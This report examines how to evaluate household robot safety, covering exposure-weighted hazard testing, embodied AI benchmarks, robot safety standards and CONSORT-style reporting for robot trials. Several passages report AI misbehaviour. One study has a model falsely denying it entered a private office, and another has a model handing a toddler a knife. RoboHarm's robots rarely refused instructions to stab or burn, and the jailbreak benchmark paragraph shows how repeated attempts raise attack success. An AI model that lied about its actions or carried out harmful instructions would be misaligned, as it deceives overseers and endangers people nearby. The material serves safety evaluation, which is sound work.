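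In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects that this treats mileage as the only thing known about the car. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had.

Suppose design reviews and staged tests make a company 90% sure that its robot injures someone at no more than one dinner in a million, leaving a 10% chance that a hidden flaw raises the rate to 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 dinners without an injury, the chance of such a flaw falls to about 0.6%. Without the earlier evidence, the company would have needed 3 million injury-free dinners to support the one-in-a-million claim. But if the flaw would raise the rate only to 1 in 100,000, the same 3,000 dinners would only lower its probability to 9.8%. Earlier evidence can therefore replace a lot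 of testing, but a short clean record mostly rules out large flaws. The company's confidence about small ones still comes from its reviews and staged tests, so a buyer needs to see those too.

### Random dinners and staged hazards

A company can look for harm by sampling dinners at random from the robot's ordinary use and counting the injuries. This estimates how often harm occurs, but it will usually find no injuries. The company can also stage hazards, for example by pushing a dummy hand into the robot's path 200 times. Staged tests find failures quickly, but their failure rate doesn't show how often the robot fails in ordinary use, because the company chose how often the hazard appeared.

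Exposure data, which record how often each hazard arises in real homes, can join the two. If hazard h arises at a share eₕ of dinners, and the robot causes harm in a share qₕ of staged trials with that hazard, the expected harm per dinner is about

Σ eₕqₕ

Suppose the company stages three hazards and takes the exposure figures from household diaries:

| Hazard | Dinners at which it arises | Harm in staged trials | Expected harms per million dinners |
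|---|---|---|---|
| Child reaches into the arm's path | 1 in 50 | 6 of 200 | 600 |
| Lit candle on the table | 1 in 20 | 2 of 200 | 500 |
| Sharp knife hidden under a napkin | 1 in 500 | 40 of 200 | 400 |

The robot caused harm in 8% of the staged trials, but the expected rate at real dinners is 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. The hidden knife is by far the robot's worst test, but it contributes least to the expected rate because it is rare. A company might still fix it first if the cuts would be worse than the burns. At a rate of 0.15%, there is a 64% chance that 300 random dinners would pass without harm, so a company that ran only those would probably have missed all three problems.

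The combined estimate is rough. Six collisions in 200 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.1% to 6.4%. If the diaries also leave it unclear whether children reach in at 1% or 4% of dinners, the rate of collisions with children could be anywhere from 1 in 9,000 dinners to 1 in 400. Exposure may also change once the robot arrives, since a moving arm could attract a child who used to ignore the dishes.

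The sum also leaves out every hazard that nobody thought to stage. Ordinary trials can reveal some of these. For example, RoboColosseum's operators had to stop two policies for safety during tests meant to measure success. A maker therefore needs both staged tests and random dinners, partly because the dinners can reveal hazards missing from the table.

### Tests of what a model says about danger

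Many embodied safety benchmarks test models without moving a robot. The best known are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. One contains questions about the risk of injury in a described scenario, one tests whether a model's answers respect the stated limits of a particular robot body, and one uses video of a developing danger. A typical question, quoted in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), is which of several physical injuries "is most likely". The scenarios draw on US injury records, and a video generator produced the clips.

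The leading models of 2025 did worse with images and video than with text. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, each of them violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, the physics and the camera view together. These models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer ones have since replaced.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the reasoning model that plans a robot's work and calls a VLA to carry it out. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This is closer to a robot's work than a multiple-choice question, but it tests only the planner's decisions, and a planner can approve a safe task that the VLA then performs dangerously.

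The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model ignore its safety rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of the time. The protection this offers depends on how often people attack. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who tried 139 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The score is also for a model rather than a complete robot, so it can't show what the arms would do after a successful attack.

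*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good answers lead to good behaviour. Five Claude models went through six everyday scenarios, first answering written hypotheticals and then controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe and honest in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

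The team designed the scenarios to expose failures and warns that its figures aren't real-world rates. Nobody knows how often a household robot would face the toddler's situation, so the 30% gives qₕ, but eₕ is unknown. Still, the comparison shows that a written test can overestimate safety by a wide margin. A bad score on a written test is probably more informative than a good one, since a model that can't recognise a danger in a plain description is unlikely to avoid it when relying on a camera.

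### Tests of what a robot does

*ResponsibleRobotBench* comes closer to testing physical behaviour, because a simulated arm carries out the model's plan. Of its 23 tasks, ten contain a hazard the robot can deal with, such as flour near a candle it has to light. Eight have no hazard, and five ask for something inherently unsafe, such as cutting a battery with a knife. Each model attempted each task 100 times, with the objects in random positions.

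On the ten tasks with a manageable hazard, the best of the five models, GPT-4o, succeeded in 82% of trials and succeeded safely in 64%, averaged over electrical, fire or chemical, and human-related hazards. Stanford's AI Index, quoted by Ticong, summarised the result as failing to complete "more than a third of tasks safely". That is accurate, but it combines the roughly 18% of trials in which the robot did the job unsafely with the roughly 18% in which it didn't do the job. Only the unsafe completions are evidence of danger, although some of the unfinished trials may also have ended unsafely.

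Recognising a hazard was often not enough for a model to finish a task safely. In a task where a robot had to cut fruit near a person's hand, GPT-4o mini identified the danger in all 100 trials but never asked for help and ended every trial unsafely. GPT-4o asked for help in 88 trials and finished safely in 80. A written test of hazard recognition would not have distinguished the two models, because both would have got full marks for noticing the hand.

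The benchmark has important limits as a guide to injuries. It judges safety by the final state of the trial, so a knife that passed close to a hand but ended up far away could count as safe. It checks conditions such as "flour away from the flame" but does not simulate burns or cuts. The models tested are also old. Zhang and colleagues also ran physical robots, with a disconnected power strip and a prop knife, but those runs illustrate the tasks rather than measure a rate.

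In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, which tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the VLA MolmoAct2 on real two-armed robots, using five deliberately hazardous instructions over 300 trials. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them by one model on one task. The other 280 or so trials produced only two. The 278 trials without an explicit refusal were not necessarily completed harmful acts, because a policy can accept an instruction and fail to carry it out. A policy that is harmless only because it fails at harmful tasks will become more dangerous as it improves, so testers should record refusals and failed attempts separately.

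Service robots in public places have had more conventional physical tests. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, testers checked whether cleaning robots stopped for obstacles and detected the edge of a staircase and test objects standing in for people. In a park set-up, the robot detected a standing child, but its vision missed the leg of a charcoal grill. These functional checks measured actual stops by physical robots, but they show only whether a safety function worked in the cases tried. The testers did not calculate how often it would fail.

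Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google DeepMind's reasoning model "successfully halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby" and resumes work once the area is clear. They don't report how many times they tried this, so readers can't set an upper limit on how often the model would miss someone.

### What the standards ask for

Unlike these benchmarks, robot safety standards mostly require the manufacturer to identify hazards and reduce them with guards, stops, and limits on speed and force. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in its first part and their installation in its second. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, the second part now includes the force and pressure limits for contact with people that used to be in a separate document. ISO 13482 covers service robots that interact with the public.

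IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, notes that most robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine. An arm bolted to a bench stops when somebody cuts its power, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) tried a different kind of stop on a Unitree G1 carrying small cubes between two workstations. Light beams guard the open side of the robot's area. When somebody crosses them, a safety-rated controller tells the robot to stop but leaves its power on. The robot then has to stop without falling, so the safety of people nearby depends partly on its own control system.

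A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that balance actively. ISO, the international standards body, lists it as a committee draft, an early stage when experts can still change the text. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication would come around mid-2028. The standard won't cover a humanoid that clears dinner tables at home, because the scope published by DIN, the German standards body, counts household robots as non-industrial. A safety claim about such a robot would have to rely on ISO 13482 instead.

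Judging by their published scopes and summaries, none of these three standards sets a minimum number of trials or a maximum harm rate for a learned policy. They do rely on numerical reliability for safety functions such as an emergency stop, which two further standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, grade. A common grade for industrial robots, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one machine. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of switches, sensors and circuits and from how the back-ups are arranged, but a neural network has no comparable table of component failures.

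Google DeepMind's person-detection stop is very different from a certified one, even if both work every time in a demonstration. The company says the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Under the standards' approach, a separate, certified device can limit the arm's speed and force whatever the policy does, so nobody has to predict the policy's behaviour to enforce those limits. But the device can't prevent harm that occurs within them. A robot could hand a toddler a knife slowly and gently without triggering a force sensor. For such harms, the maker needs evidence about the policy from staged tests, exposure data and a long record of use.

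### Which evidence survives an update?

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that evidence from past operation counts fully only if everything stays the same. Robot policies rarely stay the same. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots in homes, each clearing one table a day, and replaces the checkpoint every month. Each version clears about 30,000 tables. Even if none of the robots causes an injury, a single version's record can't rule out injury rates below 1 in 10,000 tables. Combining a year of records would lower that ceiling to about 1 in 120,000, but only for the average over all twelve versions. If the latest version is worse, the good records of the earlier eleven would help hide it.

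Some evidence carries over better than the rest:

- **Certified limits and stops** remain valid if the update doesn't touch them and the robot still works within the speeds, loads and places the certificate assumed. If a new policy carries heavier pans, the robot may need a longer distance to stop.
- **Exposure data** mostly describe the household, so the company can reuse them. It should check them again if the update adds tasks or changes when the robot works.
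- **Staged tests** of the old policy don't show how the new one will behave. The company should repeat all of them, including hazards the update wasn't meant to affect, since training that teaches the robot to avoid candles could make it worse at noticing hands.
- **Clean dinners** with the old policy are useful background, to the extent that the company can show that the new policy behaves similarly.

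It is difficult to show that two versions behave similarly. A company can replay recorded camera images through both and compare the movements each one produces. Large differences would show where to test, but small ones don't prove that the versions are equally safe, because they can add up over a whole dinner.

Gao and colleagues require validation before new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are released, and they treat release and activation on a robot as separate steps. A company could therefore launch an update gradually. It could repeat the 600 staged trials and then install the new version in 50 homes for six days, giving 300 dinners. If the update had raised the injury rate to 1 in 100 dinners, the company would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury before the other 950 homes received it. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance would be only 26%, so the company would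 still have to watch the first months of the full launch closely and be able to restore the old version.

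## What can clinical-trial reporting standards teach?

A company may repeat 600 staged trials after every update, but buyers will see only what it reports. If the report leaves out the trials that staff stopped halfway, even a careful test can mislead buyers. Clinical trials have the same problem, and medical researchers have had a reporting standard to address it, CONSORT, since 1996.

### Why CONSORT arose and what it requires

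Reports of clinical trials often omit facts that readers need to judge the results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites an older study in which 89% of reports on rheumatoid arthritis trials did not describe the mechanism for assigning patients to treatments. The mechanism matters because a doctor who knows that the next patient enrolled will get the new drug can wait to enroll a healthier patient. Trials with poor or unclear safeguards against this have tended to report larger benefits than trials with good safeguards.

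Two groups proposed reporting standards in 1994, and their work led to CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) in 1996. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the latest version in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, with a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. They surveyed 317 people, including statisticians, doctors, journal editors and patient representatives, and then discussed the results with 30 experts. The guiding principle is that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done", as the statistician Douglas Altman wrote.

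The checklist covers the whole trial, from its registration and funding to its limitations. Some of the items added in 2025 would be just as useful for robots: where readers can get the data and code, how researchers looked for harm, how they delivered the treatment in practice, and whom they counted in each analysis. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers should report both absolute and relative effects. If an update lowers a robot's failure rate from 4% to 2%, the maker can advertise "half as many failures", but a report with both figures would also show that the rate fell by only two percentage points.

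CONSORT sets no minimum standard for the trial itself. A trial with twelve patients could satisfy every item on the checklist, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade a trial's quality.

### How the flow diagram works

The flow diagram accounts for everyone who might have been in the trial, at four stages:

1. **Enrolment:** how many people the researchers assessed, how many they turned away or who declined, and why.
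2. **Allocation:** how many people the researchers assigned to each treatment, and how many of those received it.
3. **Follow-up:** how many people in each group stopped the treatment or left the trial, and why.
4. **Analysis:** how many people in each group count towards the main result, and why any do not.

A reader can subtract the losses at each stage and check that the remaining numbers match. The losses matter because people who leave a trial are rarely typical. If a drug makes the weakest patients so ill that they drop out, the patients who remain will look healthier than the group that started.

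Robot trials can go missing in the same way. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, the September 2026 study that excluded some pot layouts before scoring them, gives enough detail for readers to reconstruct most of a flow account. It compares five versions of π0.5, four of which also learned to predict how the camera image would change. In each block, every policy attempts the same instruction on the same layout three times.

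| Stage | Blocks | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Considered | 33 | Not given |
| Excluded before scoring, because the pot lid started on the mat and the team could not reliably reproduce the layout | 5 | Not given |
| First sessions, with three policies | 25 | 225 |
| Later sessions on the same layouts, with the other two policies | The same 25 | 150 |
| Extra pot layouts, with all five policies together | 3 | 45 |
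| Analysed | 28 | 420 (84 per policy) |

Of the 28 blocks, 7 used familiar conditions, 10 used a blurred camera image and 11 used unfamiliar pot layouts. A complete account would also include the number of trials the operator stopped or repeated for each policy, even if it was zero.

The excluded layouts were common in the team's recordings. The robot picked the lid up from the mat in 25 of the 100 training demonstrations and spare recordings of the pot task. A claim about how well these policies open pots therefore does not cover that starting position.

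A reader who knows how many blocks were excluded can also calculate how much they could have changed the results. Under changed conditions (the blurred image and the unfamiliar pots), the best policy succeeded in 71% of its trials, and the policy that had learned no prediction succeeded in 46%. If the five excluded blocks had counted, and the best policy had failed all 15 of its trials in them while the other had succeeded in all 15, the rates would have been 58% and 56%. Even this extremely unlikely result would have left the best policy ahead overall, but on the pot layouts alone it would have turned a lead of 64% to 39% into a deficit of 44% to 58%.

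### Scoring aborted trials two ways

Evaluators have to decide how to count trials that started but never finished. Hopewell and colleagues describe intention-to-treat analysis, the approach statisticians usually recommend. It counts all participants in the group to which researchers assigned them, whether or not they completed their treatment. A per-protocol analysis counts only the participants who finished the trial without a major departure from the plan.

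Suppose a laboratory compares two table-clearing policies, and the operator stops any trial in which the arm is about to hit something.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Trials the operator stopped | 20 | 2 |
| Trials completed | 80 | 98 |
| Successes | 72 | 78 |
| Success rate in completed trials | 90% | 80% |
| Success rate in all assigned trials | 72% | 78% |

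Policy A looks better if the laboratory leaves out the stopped trials and worse if it counts them as failures. The lower rates, which include the stopped trials, matter more to a household. RoboColosseum's organisers also counted trials they cancelled for safety as failures.

Repeating the stopped trials would not solve the problem. If the operator reran each of policy A's stopped trials until it finished, the laboratory would have 100 completed trials with a success rate of about 90%. Those trials would have taken about 125 attempts, but readers would know this only if the report included the number of attempts.

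Intention-to-treat analysis counts patients in their original group even if they switch treatments, a rule that transfers poorly to robot evaluation. Medicine uses it because patients often switch in response to how the first treatment is going. If an operator loads policy B by mistake when policy A was scheduled, the mistake has nothing to do with how well A works, so A should not get credit for B's success. The laboratory should report the mistake and either count the trial for the policy that ran or repeat it.

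### CONSORT items for a robot

Most of the other items have a fairly close counterpart:

| CONSORT item | In a clinical trial | For the table-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility of participants | Which patients could join | The task frame: which homes, tables and objects the laboratory could draw |
| Eligibility of staff and sites | Which surgeons and hospitals took part | Which operators and test sites, and how much practice the operators had |
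| Intervention, as planned and as delivered | The drug and dose, and what patients took | The policy version, robot and settings, and all human help, on site or remote |
| Outcomes | Blood pressure after six months | The success criterion, time limit and any progress score |
| Harms | Side effects, and how researchers looked for them | Collisions, breakages and safety stops, and who or what was watching for them |
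| Sample size and stopping | Why 300 patients, and when the trial could end early | Why 100 trials, and when testing could end early |
| Allocation | How chance decided who got which treatment | How chance decided the order of the policies for each starting arrangement |
| Concealment | Whether a doctor could learn the next assignment before enrolling a patient | Whether the tester could learn the next policy before laying the table |
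| Blinding | Which people did not know the treatment | Which of the people who set up, ran, scored and analysed the trials did not know the policy |
| Baseline data | Age and health of each group | The starting arrangements that each policy faced |
| Participant flow | Patients assigned, lost and analysed | Trials planned, started, stopped, repeated and analysed, for each policy |
| Funding and interests | Who paid, and who owns shares | Who paid, who built the policy and who chose the hardware |

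The blinding row lists separate roles because "double-blind" is too vague. When researchers asked investigators from 200 "double-blind" trials who had been blinded, they got 18 different combinations of roles.

Harms need their own row because a success rate can't show them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the scorer fill in a form after each trial, with questions such as whether the robot hit anything unexpectedly. On their pancake task, the second-best policy collided with something in 2 of 17 trials, while the other two had no collisions in a combined 41 trials. These numbers are too small to rank the policies for safety, but a report that counted only served pancakes would have omitted the collisions.

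The same team suggests that a task's designer should write its success criterion and someone else should do the scoring. If the scorer has to ask what the criterion means before applying it, the wording is ambiguous.

### Extensions for AI and for surgery

CONSORT has extensions for particular kinds of trial, including CONSORT-AI for medical treatments that involve artificial intelligence. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to the 2010 checklist. Under these items, researchers should report which version of the AI they used, how people interacted with it and what skill they needed, what errors it made, and whether outsiders can access it. According to the explanation of the version item, they should also report whether the version changed during the trial.

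Another item covers how the researchers fitted the AI into each hospital, including any extra training on local data. For robots, this information would help a buyer interpret results like those in RoboColosseum, where π0.5 achieved its best success rates after training in the places where it was tested.

CONSORT-AI also distinguishes between excluding patients and excluding the input data that the AI needs. A patient may qualify for a trial but have a scan too blurred for the AI to read. The equivalent for a robot would be a home that qualifies but is so dim at dinner that the cameras see almost nothing. If the maker leaves out test runs in those conditions, the results will overstate how well the robot works for buyers who dine in dim light.

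SPIRIT-AI, which the same initiative developed alongside CONSORT-AI, applies to the protocol that researchers write before a trial. Readers can compare the protocol with the trial report to spot outcome switching.

Both of these guidelines suit trials that are large enough to test whether a treatment works. *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (DECIDE-AI), by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, covers an earlier stage, when doctors first use an AI system with a few patients. Researchers then want to know how the system performs in a real clinic, whether it is safe and how people work with it. A robot maker could report the same things about its first ten homes. A success rate from so few homes would have a very wide margin of error, so it would be more useful to know whether, for example, a three-year-old climbs onto the robot.

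Surgery may be a closer match for robots than drugs are. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains that an operation's result depends on the surgeon's skill, that surgeons keep modifying new techniques, and that strong preferences can make it hard to assign patients at random. Surgeons therefore developed IDEAL, a staged framework for testing new operations and devices, first published in 2009. The table follows the stages in *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, with a preliminary stage 0 for simulation, and adds a possible equivalent for our robot.

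| IDEAL stage | Purpose in surgery | Possible equivalent for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Simulation | Testing before any patient is involved | Simulated dinners, and staged hazards with dummies |
| 1. Idea | Proof of concept in fewer than ten highly selected patients | The first successful trials, or an honestly labelled video |
| 2a. Development | Refinement in a few selected patients | A few volunteer homes, while the policy is still changing |
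| 2b. Exploration | Learning from wider use | Many kinds of home, to settle the task frame and success criterion |
| 3. Assessment | A formal test of the finished technique | A large registered test of a frozen policy |
| 4. Long-term study | Surveillance | Records from working deployments |

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, relays advice to examine the AI components of surgical robots separately before testing them in simulation and then in patients. A good video of a public demonstration is evidence for stage 1 of this framework, and a company that goes from there to selling thousands of robots has skipped most of it.

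Surgical robots, too, often reach hospitals before they are fully evaluated. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most platforms had published evaluations only up to IDEAL stage 2b. Only Intuitive's platform had been fully evaluated, and the company had had more than twenty years to collect the data. According to IDEAL's own team, cited in the review, competition between companies can drive hospitals to adopt robots before a full evaluation.

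### Where robots differ from patients

Most clinical trials compare two separate groups of people because a doctor can't return a patient to their original state and try the other drug. A robotics laboratory can set up the same scene again for every policy, so a robot test is more like a crossover trial, in which each patient takes both treatments in turn. CONSORT has an extension for this design. The main danger in a crossover trial is that the first treatment affects the results of the second. In a robot test, one policy's trial might leave grease on the gripper pads or warm the motors before the next policy runs, so a report should describe the order of the policies and what staff cleaned, replaced or cooled between trials.

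A laboratory can repeat 50 short robot trials in an afternoon, whereas nobody can rerun a five-year heart study without anyone noticing. The flow account for a robot evaluation should therefore begin with every set of trials run on the policy and task being evaluated, including the sets the laboratory decided not to use.

Policies also change faster than drugs, which contain the same molecule from batch to batch. A checkpoint released a month later may behave differently. Liu and colleagues left continuously learning systems out of CONSORT-AI because medicine had no tangible examples in 2020. According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the experts behind DECIDE-AI were split over whether researchers should modify a system during its evaluation, since changes can make the results hard to interpret.

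Suppose a maker updates its robot's policy after 60 of 100 test dinners. The robot cleared 54 of the first 60 tables (90%) and 26 of the other 40 (65%). The overall rate of 80% describes neither version and overstates the performance of the one customers will get. A maker that can't freeze its policy for the whole test should at least report a separate flow account for each version.

The sampling unit is also harder to identify in a robot study than in a drug trial. A drug trial with 420 patients usually has 420 separate cases, but the 420 trials in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* come from 28 blocks. The team therefore resampled whole blocks to calculate its confidence intervals. For the best policy under changed conditions, this gives an interval of 57% to 84%, whereas treating its 63 trials as independent would give about 59% to 81%.

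Each policy in the physical trials also came from a single training run, so these trials compare training methods using only one case per method. (The team's simulated tests used three runs per method.) CONSORT's extension for cluster trials, in which researchers assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment, is a useful model because it requires researchers to report the number of groups as well as the number of people.

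The most important limitation is that good reporting doesn't make a task representative. A company could meet every reporting requirement while testing its robot only on dry, well-spaced plates, although the report would at least make it easy to see how narrow the test was.

For robots, CONSORT may put too little weight on how widely a result applies. Hopewell and colleagues consider the number of people assessed for eligibility arguably less important than the later counts, because it affects only how widely the result applies. The 2025 version also moved generalisability from its own item into the item on limitations. Those choices are reasonable for a drug, since bodies are fairly similar and doctors can judge whether their patients resemble those in the trial. For a household robot, I would put the number of homes considered at the top of the page. If a maker considered 600 homes and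 rejected 480 because they had stairs, pets or small children, buyers need to know that before they read the success rate for the other 120.

### Does CONSORT improve reporting?

The largest body of evidence comes from *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), which summarizes a systematic review for the Cochrane Library. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of complete reporting.

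Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe how researchers concealed upcoming assignments, the largest significant difference for a single item. They were also about 60% more likely to explain the sample size and how the researchers generated the random sequence. The other two significant differences were in the explanation of the trial's rationale and in the total score. Endorsing journals did no better at describing the treatments or the eligibility rules. Their reporting of participant flow, which may be the most useful part of CONSORT for robots, was better on average, but not significantly.

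None of the 50 evaluations randomly assigned journals to CONSORT. Journals that endorse it may also have stricter editors, so they might have published better reports without it. Four of the five authors worked for CONSORT, three of them as its executive. They acknowledge both problems, and they used a stricter significance level than usual because many of the evaluations were weak.

"Endorsement" also covered different practices. A journal counted as endorsing CONSORT if it merely recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues could not determine how many journals checked whether authors followed it. Reporting improved but often remained poor. In 2009, 13 years after CONSORT appeared, only 263 of 469 trials (56%) included a flow diagram, according to a figure quoted in *The effect of the CONSORT statement*. Hopewell and colleagues cite an evaluation of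 more than 176,000 trials in which the share of reports describing allocation concealment rose from 5.1% in 1966–90 to 19.3% in 2010–18.

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 AI trials published after CONSORT-AI came out. The median trial satisfied 90% of the items, but only 20% of trials satisfied the item on the version of the AI, 42% the item on access to the AI or its code, and 31% the item on access to the full protocol. The 20% figure may be too high, because the team counted an item as satisfied when it didn't apply.

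A high average can hide the most important omission. A robot report that satisfied 13 of the 14 AI items would score 93%, but if the missing item was the policy version, buyers could not tell whether the results applied to the robot on sale.

Requiring a checklist seems to work better than recommending one. In journals that required the 2010 version of CONSORT, the median AI trial satisfied 92% of items, compared with 82% in journals that did not. Only two of the 52 journals required CONSORT-AI. Each published one of the 65 trials, and both trials satisfied every item. Two trials are far too few to prove much, and careful researchers may choose strict journals, but the pattern is consistent with enforcement helping.

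### Checklists for AI and for robots

Two proposals from 2026 extend these ideas to AI outside medicine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines based on five principles. The principles are openness and four kinds of validity: whether a study measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, how widely the result applies, and whether the statistics support the conclusion.

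These guidelines apply to studies that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their outcomes with those of people without it. Such a study can measure how much a robot helps a family, which is arguably more useful to them than knowing how often it succeeds. A maker could lend robots to a random 200 of 400 households and compare how many minutes a week people in each group spend clearing up, including time spent watching and rescuing the robot. A robot that clears 86% of tables might save a family very little time if somebody has to stand beside it.

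The guidelines also cover problems that the team finds neglected in CONSORT-AI and similar standards, such as mid-study updates and people in the comparison group gaining access to the AI. They set a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. At that level, detecting the difference between robot policies with true success rates of 60% and 70% would take about 600 trials per policy, up from about 350.

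In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) focus more on what exactly researchers tested. They audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation, and they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A robotics paper would make the same mistake if it concluded that "robots can't load dishwashers" because one checkpoint failed, or that they can because one succeeded.

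Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting a model's version and settings. Researchers can use it alone or add it to a standard such as CONSORT-AI. It would help with the item that AI trials report worst, though it is still a draft open to public comment. It was designed for tests of language models, so a robot report would still need to describe the arm, the starting arrangements, any human help and any collisions.

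In robotics, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask researchers to report the success criterion, the initial conditions, the number of trials, a statistical analysis and a written description of how the policy failed. This is probably the best starting point for a robot checklist, although it comes from one team at a university and a company's research institute rather than from a survey of several hundred people. Among other proposals, Sunday's Solve standard includes the extra training needed in a new place, Gao and colleagues want evaluators to explain how they treat retries and assistance, and Jiang and colleagues want the outcome of every trial. A shared standard would have to combine these lists, and I think it should add a flow account, which would expose several kinds of selection at once.

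### Who could enforce a robot standard?

Journals have the longest record of enforcing reporting standards, but their results are mixed. Two of the leading journals that endorse CONSORT rejected every letter that Goldacre and colleagues sent them about switched outcomes. Many robotics papers also appear at conferences, where reviewers have a few weeks to read several papers. These reviewers are unlikely to check thirty items properly, but they could easily notice a missing flow account, and organisers could return papers without one unreviewed. Gringras and Salahshoor also propose that funders make grants conditional on disclosure, so researchers would know about the requirement before they run the trials.

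None of this affects a company that publishes a video and a press release. Large buyers have more influence because they can refuse to pay. A hotel group could require the flow account in its contract, with a separate line for trials that staff stopped. A single family has no such power, but a consumer organisation could print "no account of stopped trials" beside a robot's advertised success rate.

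Regulators can require every maker to report, as they already do with crashes of driverless cars. Harms would probably be the easiest place to start, because safety regulators usually deal with collisions, injuries and safety stops, and reporting these doesn't require agreement on what counts as a clean table. But regulators are slow, and a detailed checklist written into law might be out of date before it took effect.

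Enforcement should take less work for robot evaluations than for clinical trials. Hospital staff have to follow patients for months to learn who dropped out, while a robot's software can record every start, stop and human command automatically. A test platform could generate the flow account from that log and attach it to each published score. An inspector would then mainly need to check that the log was complete, for example by comparing it with video from a few randomly chosen days.
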